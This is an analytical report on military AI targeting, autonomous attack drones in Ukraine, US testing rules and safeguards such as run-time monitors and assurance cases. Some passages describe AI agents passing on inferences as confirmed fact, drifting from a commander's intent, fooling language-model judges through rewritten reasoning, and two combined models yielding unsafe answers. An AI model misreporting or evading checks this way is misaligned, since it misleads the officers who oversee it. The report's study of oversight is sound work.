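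Stored conclusions can also mislead the officer who approves a target. When one watch relieves another, the agent passes on sensor observations and its own inferences without marking which is which. Suppose an agent infers from an old record that a building is still a barracks, and stores that conclusion. A week later, a second agent may summarise it as a confirmed barracks. The officer then reads two statements that seem to support each other but both come from the same outdated record.

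An AI agent that ranks targets may also drift from its goal. If it moves a target up the list, the cause could be new intelligence or a misinterpretation of the commander's intent, and the list looks the same in both cases. A detector can't make this error because it isn't given the commander's intent as an input.

Richard and colleagues derived these problems largely from how agents work and from civilian research. They didn't test a military system, and their scenarios are illustrations. Classified programmes may already deal with some of the problems. They caution that an operator's presence alone doesn't establish oversight. They don't assess how to prove that supervision works, because this requires experiments on people, which their collection of testing methods didn't include.

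### Software as a check on people

People have made serious targeting errors without automated targeting. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence staff located the wrong building and the databases used to check for such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. Human judgement alone is therefore not a safe baseline, and computers should be good at finding outdated records. A simple rule that rejects any target without a recent image might have stopped the Minab strike.

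Palantir has since added such a function to Maven. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the software now re-examines the intelligence behind a target, checks for reasons to disqualify it, and has already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, but the source is anonymous and gave no numbers.

Software can help analysts find outdated records in target lists. American and Israeli forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first month of the Iran war, according to O'Connor. Suppose that 1% of a list that long, or 130 entries, rest on outdated records. A program that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the sound entries will raise 748 warnings, of which 104 are right. That 14% precision would be far too low to justify attacks, but it is very useful for choosing which entries to recheck, because a false warning wastes time or delays a strike instead of killing someone.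 At 15 minutes each, analysts could check all the warnings in 187 hours, compared with 3,250 hours for the whole list.

The program would still pass 26 wrong entries, and staff might check those less carefully because the program had not flagged them. A fair test would therefore measure analysts and software together. Evaluators could insert known errors, such as former barracks that are now clinics, into realistic target lists, then give the lists to analysts with the software, analysts without it, and the software alone. The analysts should work at wartime speed and not know how many errors there are. This would show how many wrong targets each group approves, how many sound ones it rejects, and whether analysts with the software catch fewer of the errors it misses than analysts without it.

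Once the software is in service, its developer can easily count the anomalies it catches, but estimating how many it misses requires independent checks on a random sample of the targets it passed, preferably before anyone attacks them.

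## Drones that complete the attack themselves, 2022 to 2026

The pilot of a small attack drone in Ukraine often loses the video feed before the drone reaches its target. Mykhailo Fedorov, the country's former defence minister, said in September 2026 that drones carried out about 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure includes drones that people steer by hand all the way, but more and more drones finish the attack under software control.

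### Why jamming created the demand

The typical attack drone at the front is a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers into the target by radio while watching video from its camera. Jamming drowns out the radio signal, so the pilot loses the video, control of the drone, or both. In 2022, an older reconnaissance drone made by the American company Skydio performed badly against Russian jamming. Skydio had designed it to American military requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was rarely a problem.

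In the 2025 CSIS report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, describes other ways operators lose control of drones. Hills and buildings block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers interfere with its drones. Even a working link can lag by two or three seconds, during which a truck driving at 40 km/h moves 22 to 33 metres.

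Last-mile autonomy is software that completes the final approach to a target after the operator's link is lost or released. The pilot finds a target, marks it on the screen and hands over control. The software then keeps the marked object in view and steers towards it. In principle it can do this without identifying the object, by following the marked part of the picture. But if smoke briefly hides the object, the software has to find it again, and then it matters whether it can distinguish one truck from another.

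According to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, these drones fly the final 100 to 1,000 metres themselves. At 100 km/h, that would take 4 to 36 seconds. If the link is down, nobody can call off the attack during that time, even if an ambulance stops beside the target.

### Three arrangements that reports merge

News reports use "autonomous" for at least three divisions of work between people and software.

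| The person chooses | The software chooses | The most worrying error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A particular object | How to reach it | Missing it, or following something else |
| An area and a class of target | Which object in the area to attack | Attacking something that only resembles the class |
| Little beyond the decision to launch | Where to search and what to attack | Attacking a wrong object anywhere within range |

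Under the American definition, a drone is a semi-autonomous weapon in the first use and an autonomous weapon in the other two. The term "last mile" is ambiguous. Wood and colleagues apply it both to weapons that make the final selection within limits set by an operator and to weapons that continue alone if they lose contact.

A drone can also change category during a flight. If jamming starts after the pilot has marked a tank, the software carries out the pilot's decision, but if it starts earlier, a drone with the right software could begin to search for a target on its own. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) describes this second arrangement, in which an operator guides the drone to the target's area and the drone then searches for and identifies the target alone.

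The first arrangement can come to resemble the second even when the link works. Martyshchenko and Kuzakov (2026), in *Знайшов – уразив*, a report for Radio Svoboda, quote someone, presumably a drone pilot, praising software that spots targets a kilometre away: "You may not even see this target." A pilot who cannot see the target and marks what the software has outlined is approving the software's choice with very little independent information.

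### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit a wall beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city less than 20 kilometres from the front. The explosion killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Andrew Kramer reported in The New York Times that an experimental AI system, not a pilot, had been guiding the drone.

The Ukrainian officials and specialists behind that account said operators had programmed the drone to fly to this particular station, where its software was supposed to choose the exact object to hit, probably propane tanks. This is the second arrangement in the table, or something between the first and second. But Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) calls the drone fully autonomous. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, goes further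 and says the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". According to the original account, people selected the station, and the drone did not hit it.

The evidence that the drones were autonomous is fairly good, though all of it comes from one side in the war. Meduza's summary of the Times article reports that the drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna proves little by itself, because a drone can follow a route programmed in advance. There is better evidence from an unencrypted computer, where investigators say they found the kinds of object the software had learned to attack. The Times's reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, but not of the one that killed the three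 people. Bondar told the newspaper that, if the findings are confirmed, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

The case shows that Russia is probably testing such drones over a city, but it provides little evidence of how well the software selects targets. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) likewise places the explosion near the station. The drone may have hit the wall because of a steering fault, and a human pilot could have hit it too. But even with better steering, the decision to attack would have been unsound, because software trained to recognise propane tanks can't determine from their shape whether they supply an army, and it may not account for people standing next to them.

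### Where "70 to 80 percent" comes from

The most quoted claim about these drones is that autonomous navigation raises their success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Breaking Defense (2025) and Euromaidan Press repeated it in March 2025, adding that the odds of a hit rise "three- or four-fold". Both took it from the CSIS report, so the three publications count as one source.

The report supports the figures with testimony. Bondar drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and writes that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies "agreed that these figures are correct". She doesn't say how many flights the figures are based on, or name a unit that kept the records. People who fly these drones every day are worth listening to, but some of the companies interviewed sell the software.

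The arithmetic is also imprecise. A rise to between 70% and 80% is a 3.5- to 4-fold improvement if the starting rate was 20%, and a 7- to 8-fold improvement if it was 10%. The starting rate also depends on the pilot. Elsewhere in the report, operators put the success rate at 10 to 15% for most missions with small, cheap drones and at 30 to 50% for highly skilled pilots. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones in all. If the first AI-enhanced drones went to the best crews, their results should be compared with the 30 to 50% rate, and the improvement would be between 1.4-fold and 2.7-fold.

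Success rates also depend on which drones are counted. For example, a unit might launch 100 drones with last-mile software. Jamming and faults bring down 30 before the pilot sees a target, another 20 find nothing to attack, and 50 lock on. If 38 of those hit, the success rate is 76% of locks but 38% of launches. The low figures for piloted drones seem to count whole missions. If the high figures for drones with last-mile software count only those that locked on, much of the apparent gain comes from leaving out the earlier failures.

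"Success" is also loosely defined. Drone operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit a tank or trench somewhere, though not necessarily where it does most damage. The report also claims that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. This may be the same estimate in another form rather than separate evidence, because a 12% success rate implies about eight drones per hit and a 75% rate implies between one and two.

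The figures also don't separate hits on the right targets from hits on the wrong ones. If a pilot marks a decoy or a farmer's truck and the drone hits it, the guidance has worked, and the unit may record a success. Even a verified 80% would therefore measure how often the software reaches what someone marked, not the false-alarm rate of software that chooses targets itself.

A small trial could confirm a difference as large as the one claimed. An army could launch 20 piloted drones and 20 with the software, choose at random which type flies each mission, and count every launch. At success rates of 15% and 75%, it should expect about three hits from the piloted drones and 15 from those with the software, a gap too wide to put down to luck. Until someone publishes such a comparison, it is reasonable to believe that last-mile software helps, because it removes a known cause of failure, but to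 treat the size of the benefit as unknown.

### The figures of 2026

The best sign of progress is a standardised test by Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed defence technology cluster, and the defence ministry. According to První zprávy's *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026), each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving ground target from more than 500 metres away and finish the attack without further help from the pilot. Systems from six of seven manufacturers passed and were recommended for purchase.

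This is better evidence than interviews, since every manufacturer faced the same task and one failed. But a pass doesn't show how often the software makes errors, and following one marked vehicle doesn't test whether it can choose among several. Brave1 states that the operator still decides when to activate the autonomous mode.

Brave1 also reported that the number of successful hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year. The increase could be due to much better software, or to ten times as many launches with the same software.

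### How widely drones choose for themselves

Many Ukrainian drones can now stay locked on a target after losing contact with their operators, Dmytro Zhluktenko told Business Insider. Zhluktenko is a former drone operator who analyses lessons learned for a Ukrainian drone regiment, and Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* relays his remarks. People still largely choose the targets. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes drones with new autonomous features in daily use along the whole front in 2025, although fully piloted drones still caused most casualties. None of these accounts gives the share of attacks that were autonomous in 2026.

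Reports disagree more about the second arrangement. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) described AI-guided drones in Ukraine as "increasingly able to choose their own targets" when jamming cuts off their operators. According to Meduza's more cautious account from August, machine vision is in large-scale use only after an operator has chosen the target, and both sides are experimenting with software that makes the final choice. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Fedorov said that Ukraine was running its own tests in Crimea. The two accounts are compatible if "able to" refers to what the drones can do rather than what they usually do.

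An expert told UNN that AI selects and recognises the targets in practically every video of Ukrainian drones hitting Russian supply vehicles at long range. If he is right, software already routinely chooses the targets in this kind of mission. But a viewer can't easily tell from a video whether software chose the truck or a pilot marked it seconds earlier.

In an earlier example, from June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian air bases in lorries and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine said that drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads were set to activate automatically when they detected a target. Air bases are well suited to automatic target detection because almost any object there with the shape of a bomber is a real bomber.

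There is little evidence for the third arrangement, in which the machine both searches for and chooses targets with little direction. After her report came out, Bondar said that "killer robots" weren't deployed in Ukraine, at least not yet, according to Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. In November 2026, Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reported that, according to activists, drones able to strike independently had been used in a few instances but not widely deployed. Their account of limited use is more credible because activists who want a ban have little reason to understate the problem. The disputed use of Kargu-2 drones in Libya in 2020 doesn't establish that any drone chose a target alone.

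### What the combat record leaves out

Armies on both sides have launched more drones than weapons testers could afford to launch in a trial. But the record of those launches is incomplete, and the missing part isn't a random sample.

Units film their hits and publish them, so the footage can overstate how often drones succeed. Suppose a unit launches 1,000 drones and 400 hit. If usable footage survives from 90% of the hits and 10% of the misses, it shows 360 hits and 60 misses, a success rate of 86% instead of 40%. Last-mile autonomy makes this problem worse because the software works alone when the link is down, which is also when the drone can't send back its last pictures. Unless a second drone is watching, the attacker may never find out what the first one hit.

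An attack on a warehouse near the village of Borysivka shows how a strike can be judged successful when its effects are only partly known. Russian jamming had brought down the drones of two pilots. A third crew marked the warehouse for a semi-autonomous drone, which lost its connection near the ground and flew into an outer wall. Another drone filmed the explosion. *Ukranian Drones*, a reposted English account, notes that harm to Russian soldiers "was unclear" but treats the position as no longer usable. That may well be right, and the steering clearly worked. The same account cites a manufacturer's pamphlet for more than 1,000 combat flights by this type of drone, but a count of flights or hits alone doesn't give a success rate.

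Air defence counts can include the failures that videos of successful interceptions leave out. Donald Hill, in *Україна вибудовує нову оборону від дронів*, reports that Ukraine had more than 300 crews flying interceptor drones in 2025. Of these, 170 shot down nothing all year and 66 shot down more than ten drones each. People fly these interceptors, and many of the unsuccessful crews were new and poorly equipped. When a Russian drone gets through a unit's sector, Ukraine now investigates why, and it has used the findings to move radars and improve training. Defenders can do this because they can see many of the drones they fail to stop, whereas an attacker has no similar list of the people and vehicles that its drones should have left alone.

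Few civilians remain near much of the front line, so a good record there can hide an inability to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, which leads to the most serious errors. On a road where 99% of the vehicles are military, software that attacked every vehicle would be right 99% of the time, but in a town where 5% are military, the same software would be wrong 95% of the time. A good record at the front is also weak evidence that software can tell friendly vehicles from hostile ones if crews use it only beyond their own lines.

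Results also go out of date quickly. In May 2026 Ukrainian interceptors destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones. Russia then launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine began shooting down fewer drones, according to *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026*, Censor.NET's summary of *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). Those defences don't rely mainly on autonomous software, but target recognition can also become less reliable when conditions change, a problem known as distribution shift. CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their software because the Russians change their decoys and camouflage. The 70–80% figure comes from interviews published in March 2025, and both the equipment and the opponents have changed since then.

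### The alternative of a drone that falls at random

Ukrainian users and developers respond to such doubts by describing what happens without the software. Zhluktenko calls target lock quite useful because operators often lose the signal before impact. When a drone is jammed, the operator can no longer control it. It may come down with its explosive wherever it happens to be, as the first drones at Borysivka did, and the crew then sends another. Ukraine also has fewer soldiers than Russia, and every failed attempt gives the enemy another chance to find the crew.

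This is a strong argument when a person has properly identified and marked the target. Last-mile software makes the explosive more likely to go where that person intended. If it saves even half as many drones per target as CSIS reports, fewer will fall in random places. The drawback is that nobody can stop the attack in its last seconds, which matters little when the target is a tank in an empty field but much more when it is on a street.

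The argument is much weaker for a drone that has lost contact and starts looking for its own target. Designers can make the drone give up the attack, an option American policy already provides for, so falling at random isn't the only alternative. A drone that falls on farmland will rarely hit anyone, but one whose software mistakes a delivery van for an army truck will steer at the van, and other drones with the same software are likely to make the same mistake.

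Better guidance makes a drone that has chosen the wrong target more likely to hit it. If two in every 100 drones head for the wrong object, those 100 drones will make an average of 0.3 wrong hits at a 15% hit rate and 1.5 at a 75% rate. They would also hit five times as many intended targets, so an army could launch a fifth as many drones and do no more harm than before. But cheaper hits also give armies a reason to attack more often.

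Some Ukrainian specialists hold a similar view. The expert who described searching drones to UNN expects operators to stay involved in the short and medium term. He warned that an error while a drone flies 200 kilometres on its own could make it a threat to civilians or Ukraine's own troops.

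## Testing rules and technical safeguards, 2012 to 2026

Armies in Ukraine mostly learn how well a drone's software works by using it. American policy has required evidence that a weapon works before it is fielded since 2012, when the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09. The current version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In June 2026, the White House ordered a revision.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

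The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires developers to test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts and uses feasible countermeasures. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected and completes its attack within the intended time and area. The 2012 version said that testing and training should "ensure" such results. The newer wording is more accurate, because no finite test can ensure them. But neither version gives a maximum error rate or a level of confidence, and the 2023 text leaves an under secretary's office to set "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". A developer with 300 failure-free trials and one with 30,000 could both claim sufficient confidence, and reviewers would have to decide whether either had run enough trials, given the harm a mistake could do.

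Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The first review examines the design and the test plans, including whether the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for the risk to everything that isn't a target. In the second, the officials check the test results, that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings and data, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

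The directive requires more testing when a weapon changes after its initial operational tests, to show that critical safety features still work. It requires a new senior review only if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. The directive doesn't define "substantially", which leaves it unclear how the rule applies to machine-learning software. Retraining a recognition program on a few thousand new images may change its answers on images it used to get right, without changing any of the code. Engineers can rerun a fixed set of safety tests after each update, but these catch only the errors they cover. The department wants fast reprogramming as well as renewed testing, but more frequent updates leave less time to test each one.

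### Exceptions and waivers

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review. Neither do operator-supervised weapons that target only objects and defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The 2023 version added a similar exception for weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some jammers, are also exempt.

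The 2012 version also required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not select new targets on their own after losing contact. The 2023 version leaves this requirement out. The practical difference is probably small, because a drone that looked for its own target after being jammed would count as an autonomous weapon and would normally need a senior review under either version.

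The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 directive did not let the waiver cover the legal review, but the 2023 version drops that restriction. The legal review is probably still required after a waiver, because another part of the directive requires it separately.

The core of the policy did not change in 2023, according to the Pentagon's account in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls the senior review "incredibly rigorous". Its written requirements are demanding, but there is no public evidence of how it works in practice, including whether it has ever stopped or changed a weapon. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.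 Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that an official who was asked again in January 2023 said he could not comment on individual weapons.

### Legal review of new weapons

Additional Protocol I requires its members to determine whether a new weapon's use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a member but carries out legal reviews under its own policy. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, its lawyers complete a preliminary review before development and a full one before fielding.

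In Britain, military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre review weapons at several stages of procurement. They ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target. They also consider damage to the environment. Since 2024, a separate directive on dependable AI has required defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for how they use AI.

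Learned software makes it harder to answer the old question of whether users can direct a weapon at a specific target. A rifle is about as accurate in a village as in a desert, but a recognition program may not be. Lawyers can therefore approve the program only for stated conditions, and they depend on testers for evidence of how it performs in them. Even after the weapon is approved, a commander must still judge whether each attack is lawful.

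### Guidance, and the people to apply it

The 2023 directive made the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer responsible for guidance on testing AI in weapons. That office published a framework for testing AI inside larger systems in April 2024. A manual on operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems followed in December, and a guide to developmental testing, which takes place earlier, came out in 2025.

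Richard and colleagues collected test practices from 26 American, British and NATO documents. They found that methods for monitoring systems in service detect changes in the incoming data better than changes in the system's behaviour. Retesting usually begins when a developer declares a new software release, so a system whose behaviour changes without one may not be retested.

Applying the guidance also takes staff. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges weapons independently of the people who buy them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said the office did redundant work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

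Under the directive, this office approves test plans for major programmes, sets standards for collecting data after fielding and decides when a changed weapon needs further tests. About half as many people now do this work, while the number of autonomous systems is growing. The amount of testing didn't also halve, because the armed services run most of the tests themselves.

### Limits on area, time and target class

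The simplest technical safeguard is to restrict where and for how long a weapon may search. Suppose a weapon examines every vehicle in an area of 10 by 10 kilometres that contains 200 civilian vehicles, and wrongly flags 1% of them as targets, or two on average. In an area of 2 by 2 kilometres with the same density of traffic, it would examine eight civilian vehicles and wrongly flag an average of 0.08.

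A smaller area improves precision only if a larger share of the vehicles there are targets, as on a road behind enemy lines that civilians have left, because the software is no better at recognising targets in a smaller area. A time limit helps because civilian vehicles can drive into the area after the commander has checked it.

A weapon can enforce limits on area and time with a navigation system and a clock, without recognising targets. But it has to enforce a limit on target class, such as an instruction to attack only tanks, with the same program that may mistake a bus for a tank.

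### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor is a separate, simpler program that watches a system in use and stops it when it leaves set limits. The monitor can be small enough for engineers to check thoroughly, even if the system it watches is a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. The US Air Force has used such a monitor on F-16s since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain and takes control if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The Air Force credits it with saving several pilots.

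To keep a drone inside a boundary, the monitor has to act while there is still room to stop. The distance it needs is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*,

where *v* is the drone's speed, *t* the monitor's reaction time, *a* the braking rate and *e* the largest possible error in the drone's position. At 100 km/h, with half a second to react and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the drone needs about 91 metres. If its position could be wrong by 50 metres, it needs about 141.

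The monitor can then guarantee that the drone stays inside, whatever its neural network outputs, as long as the brakes work and the position error is no larger than 50 metres. Jamming of satellite navigation can make the error much larger. A monitor designed to be cautious would then stop the drone earlier or end the mission, even though jamming is the main reason armies want autonomous drones.

A monitor of this kind can't determine whether a person inside the boundary is a lawful target. If a soldier is aiming a rifle at one spot, and another soldier surrenders in that same place a minute later, the monitor receives the same position and approach speed both times. Both moments also fall within the time limit, so its rules must allow both attacks or forbid both. To separate the two cases, the monitor would need to recognise surrender, which would make it another recognition program with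 the same shortage of reliable labels. A monitor could instead forbid any attack near a detected person, but that fails when the detector misses people, as the civilian detectors tested in simulated darkness did.

### Formal verification of neural networks

Testing checks a program only on the inputs that someone tries. Formal verification proves mathematically that the program has a stated property for every input in a stated set.

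The best-known example for neural networks is *Reluplex* (2017), by Katz, Barrett and colleagues. They examined 45 networks from an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and took five inputs, such as the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft. It either advised a turn or reported "no conflict". One property they checked was that the network would never report "no conflict" if the other aircraft was straight ahead and coming closer, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

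Each neuron in these networks either passes on its input or outputs zero. For any given combination of these behaviours, the network reduces to simple linear equations, but 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues' program rules out huge groups of combinations at a time, much as branch and bound does for weapon assignments. Some of their cases still ran out of time, and they proved that the general problem is NP-complete. In another case they found an input that violated the property, which is useful because engineers can then fix the fault.

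Later tools can handle some image-recognition networks with millions of adjustable numbers, but the property they prove is usually much weaker. They start with one image and show that the network's label stays the same if every pixel changes by no more than a tiny amount:

label(*x*′) = label(*x*) whenever |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*.

Here *x* is the original image, *x*′ the altered one and ε the largest change allowed. The proof protects against some deliberate tricks, but it does not cover a branch across a tank's hull, which changes many pixels by far more than ε. If the network has labelled a bus as a tank, the proof shows only that the network will still label it a tank after small changes.

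Nobody can yet prove that a network never mistakes a bus for a tank, because the proof would need a mathematical description of every image that shows a bus. The collision-avoidance networks did not have this problem because their inputs were quantities such as distance and speed, which are easy to specify mathematically. Formal verification is therefore more useful for a monitor, or for a small network that works with measured quantities, than for a seeker that processes images.

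Proofs also tend to assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In 2020 Jia and Rinard used rounding errors to find inputs on which supposedly verified networks failed. Lockheed Martin's dogfighting software was similarly sensitive to the last decimal places of its numbers.

### Holding fire when the software is unsure

Designers can make a weapon hold fire unless the recognition score is above a threshold, and under some conditions they can guarantee a limit on how often harmless objects will pass it. Suppose a tester scores 999 harmless objects and sets the threshold at the highest score. If the next harmless object comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it ranks first and passes the threshold is at most 1 in 1,000.

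This method, a simple case of conformal prediction, works even if the scores are badly calibrated. But the 1 in 1,000 is an average over all the sets of 999 objects the tester might have collected. To be 95% confident about a particular threshold, the tester needs about 3,000 objects, the same number the 3/*n* rule gives.

The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. For the Air Force's experimental program, the sensor and viewing angle changed, so the guarantee for a threshold set on the old images would not have covered the new ones. Strict thresholds can also make a weapon useless. If one of the 999 objects is a convincing decoy that scores 0.98, the weapon will not engage any real tank that scores lower. Holding fire can be dangerous, for example when a ship is under missile attack.

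### Logs and staged fielding

Investigators can learn from the log of an attack to help prevent later ones, though the log can't prevent the attack it records. For example, the tapes from USS Vincennes showed that the airliner had been climbing when the crew reported that it was descending.

Richard and colleagues describe tools that save every response an AI agent receives from a model, database or sensor, so that engineers can replay the run and change one thing at a time. Replay reproduces only what the tools captured. Richard and colleagues also want each item in an agent's memory to be labelled with its source, which developers seldom do. Small attack drones may leave no log at all, because the explosion destroys it and jamming may stop the drone from sending a copy.

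Staged fielding means increasing a system's autonomy step by step. The software might first run without controlling anything, then propose attacks for a person to approve, and later attack under supervision in one area. Each stage provides evidence from real conditions while the consequences of mistakes are still limited, but that evidence covers only the conditions of that stage. If the software makes no errors in 300 independent cases on the open sea, its error rate there is probably below 1%, but its error rate in a harbour full of ferries remains unknown.

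A high approval rate is also hard to interpret, because the software may be good or officers may have stopped checking its recommendations. Richard and colleagues suggest recording which recommendations officers reject and why.

### A proposal for testing command agents

In their August 2026 paper on AI agents in military command, Richard and colleagues propose arranging test results as an assurance case. An assurance case consists of claims about the system, evidence for them, and an argument that the evidence still applies when the system is in use. They think agents, which can change in use, weaken this argument most.

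The paper replaces the broad claim that an agent is reliable with ten narrower ones. Some are about a single agent, such as that it works within a declared mission, that testers can recognise a dangerous plan even when the final answer looks acceptable, and that a separate check stops forbidden actions before they happen. Others are that testers can tell a real change in behaviour from random variation, find its cause, and correct a false belief everywhere the agent has stored it. The rest cover teams of agents, whose errors can pass from one to another.

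Teams of AI systems need to be tested together, because systems that are safe individually may be unsafe in combination. In one experiment the paper cites, an attacker got unsafe answers 43% of the time by combining two language models that each gave such answers less than 3% of the time on their own.

Some of the suggested tools are weak. One holds an agent to a rule with a stated probability, but an agent that keeps the rule in 99% of independent steps has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a violation. Another uses a language model to judge the agent's work. In one study, rewriting the agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised such judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%.

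The most practical suggestion is to make approval expire. An army could keep an unchanged copy of the system it tested, periodically give that copy and the system in use the same live inputs, and reopen the approval if their behaviour diverges. A named person or office would be responsible for any uncertainty that tests can't remove.

Nobody has tried the whole scheme on a military system. Richard and colleagues interviewed a dozen experts, but many of the methods they recommend come from preprints. Their paper proposes how to gather evidence about command agents but doesn't provide any.

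### The counter-drone memo of September 2026

The Pentagon has made approvals faster for one kind of weapon, systems that defend American forces and bases against drones. Hegseth signed a memo on these systems on 28 September 2026. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo deals with delays in safety reviews and radio-frequency permits, among other things. Hegseth wrote that protection against drones "will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions". He argues that waiting is also dangerous, because a base without a working defence is exposed until the paperwork is finished.

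According to ExecutiveGov, if another service or federal agency has already approved a configuration or accepted a test result, officials must use that approval or result to speed up approval for commanders facing the same threat. When tests show low or manageable risk, officials are to give interim or time-limited approvals while the longer-term paperwork continues. A task force keeps the shared technical data and hazard assessments.

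According to the official release, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, services may skip a repeat safety review only for the same system, configuration and use, and only if no material change has created a new risk. Legal reviews still take place, though generally within ten days of the lawyers receiving the necessary information. The memo doesn't change the rules on when forces may use these systems, and it doesn't authorise anyone to break the law or compromise public safety.

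It makes sense to reuse one base's test results at a similar base rather than repeat 3,000 trials, but two bases can face the same threat without being similar. The threat affects how many hostile drones a system misses, while false alarms depend on everything else in the sky, such as birds, hobby drones and rescue helicopters. A system tested in the desert may face the same hostile drones at a base beside a city, but very different harmless traffic.

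Under existing policy, an operator-supervised gun that defends a staffed base against a sudden drone attack is exempt from senior review. The safety, legal and technical reviews that Hegseth wants to speed up may therefore be the main checks it gets.

The memo also puts more pressure on officials who refuse than on those who approve. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) reports that officials must document every denial and send it to the task force, and that the matter goes to Hegseth's office after 30 days without a decision. The official release mentions no similar report for approvals that turn out badly. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a revised version dated 5 November, under which officials record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". The corrections mostly concerned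 which lawyers handle the reviews.

### An assurance case for one base-defence gun

Suppose an air base wants a gun that shoots down small drones, with fewer than one wrong engagement a year. The gun may fire only within a fixed sector of the sky, and an operator can stop it at any time.

If 200 harmless objects pass through the sector every day, the gun examines 73,000 a year, so its false-alarm rate has to be below 1 in 73,000. By the 3/*n* rule, that takes 219,000 observations without an error. The base can collect them safely by letting the software watch with the gun disabled, but this would take three years. Ten similar bases could do it in about 110 days if they pooled their results, which is the best argument for the sharing that Hegseth ordered. (Birds in a flock are not independent observations, so the real figure would be longer.)

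Operators should catch some of the software's mistakes. If they caught 90%, the software could make up to ten mistakes a year, and one base could demonstrate that rate in about 110 days. Testers could insert false tracks into the operators' screens, and 29 catches in 29 attempts would support the 90% figure. But people find mistakes more easily when mistakes are common, and in real use they would be very rare.

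| Claim | Evidence the base could collect | Can present evidence support it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The gun never fires outside its sector | Proof of a simple monitor, and trials of the gun's sensors and controls | Yes, within the tested conditions |
| It stops promptly when the operator orders it to | Timed trials | Yes |
| It wrongly engages fewer than 1 in 73,000 harmless objects at this base | Long observation with the gun disabled | Not yet, but it could |
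| The same rate holds at other bases and in other seasons | Observation in each place and season | No, until someone collects it |
| Operators catch nine in ten mistakes | Inserted false tracks | Only partly, because real mistakes are rarer |
| The rate holds when an enemy tries to cause mistakes | Attacks by a test team | No, only for the methods the team tries |
| A retrained version is as reliable as the old one | A fixed set of safety tests, then new observation | Not from the fixed tests alone |
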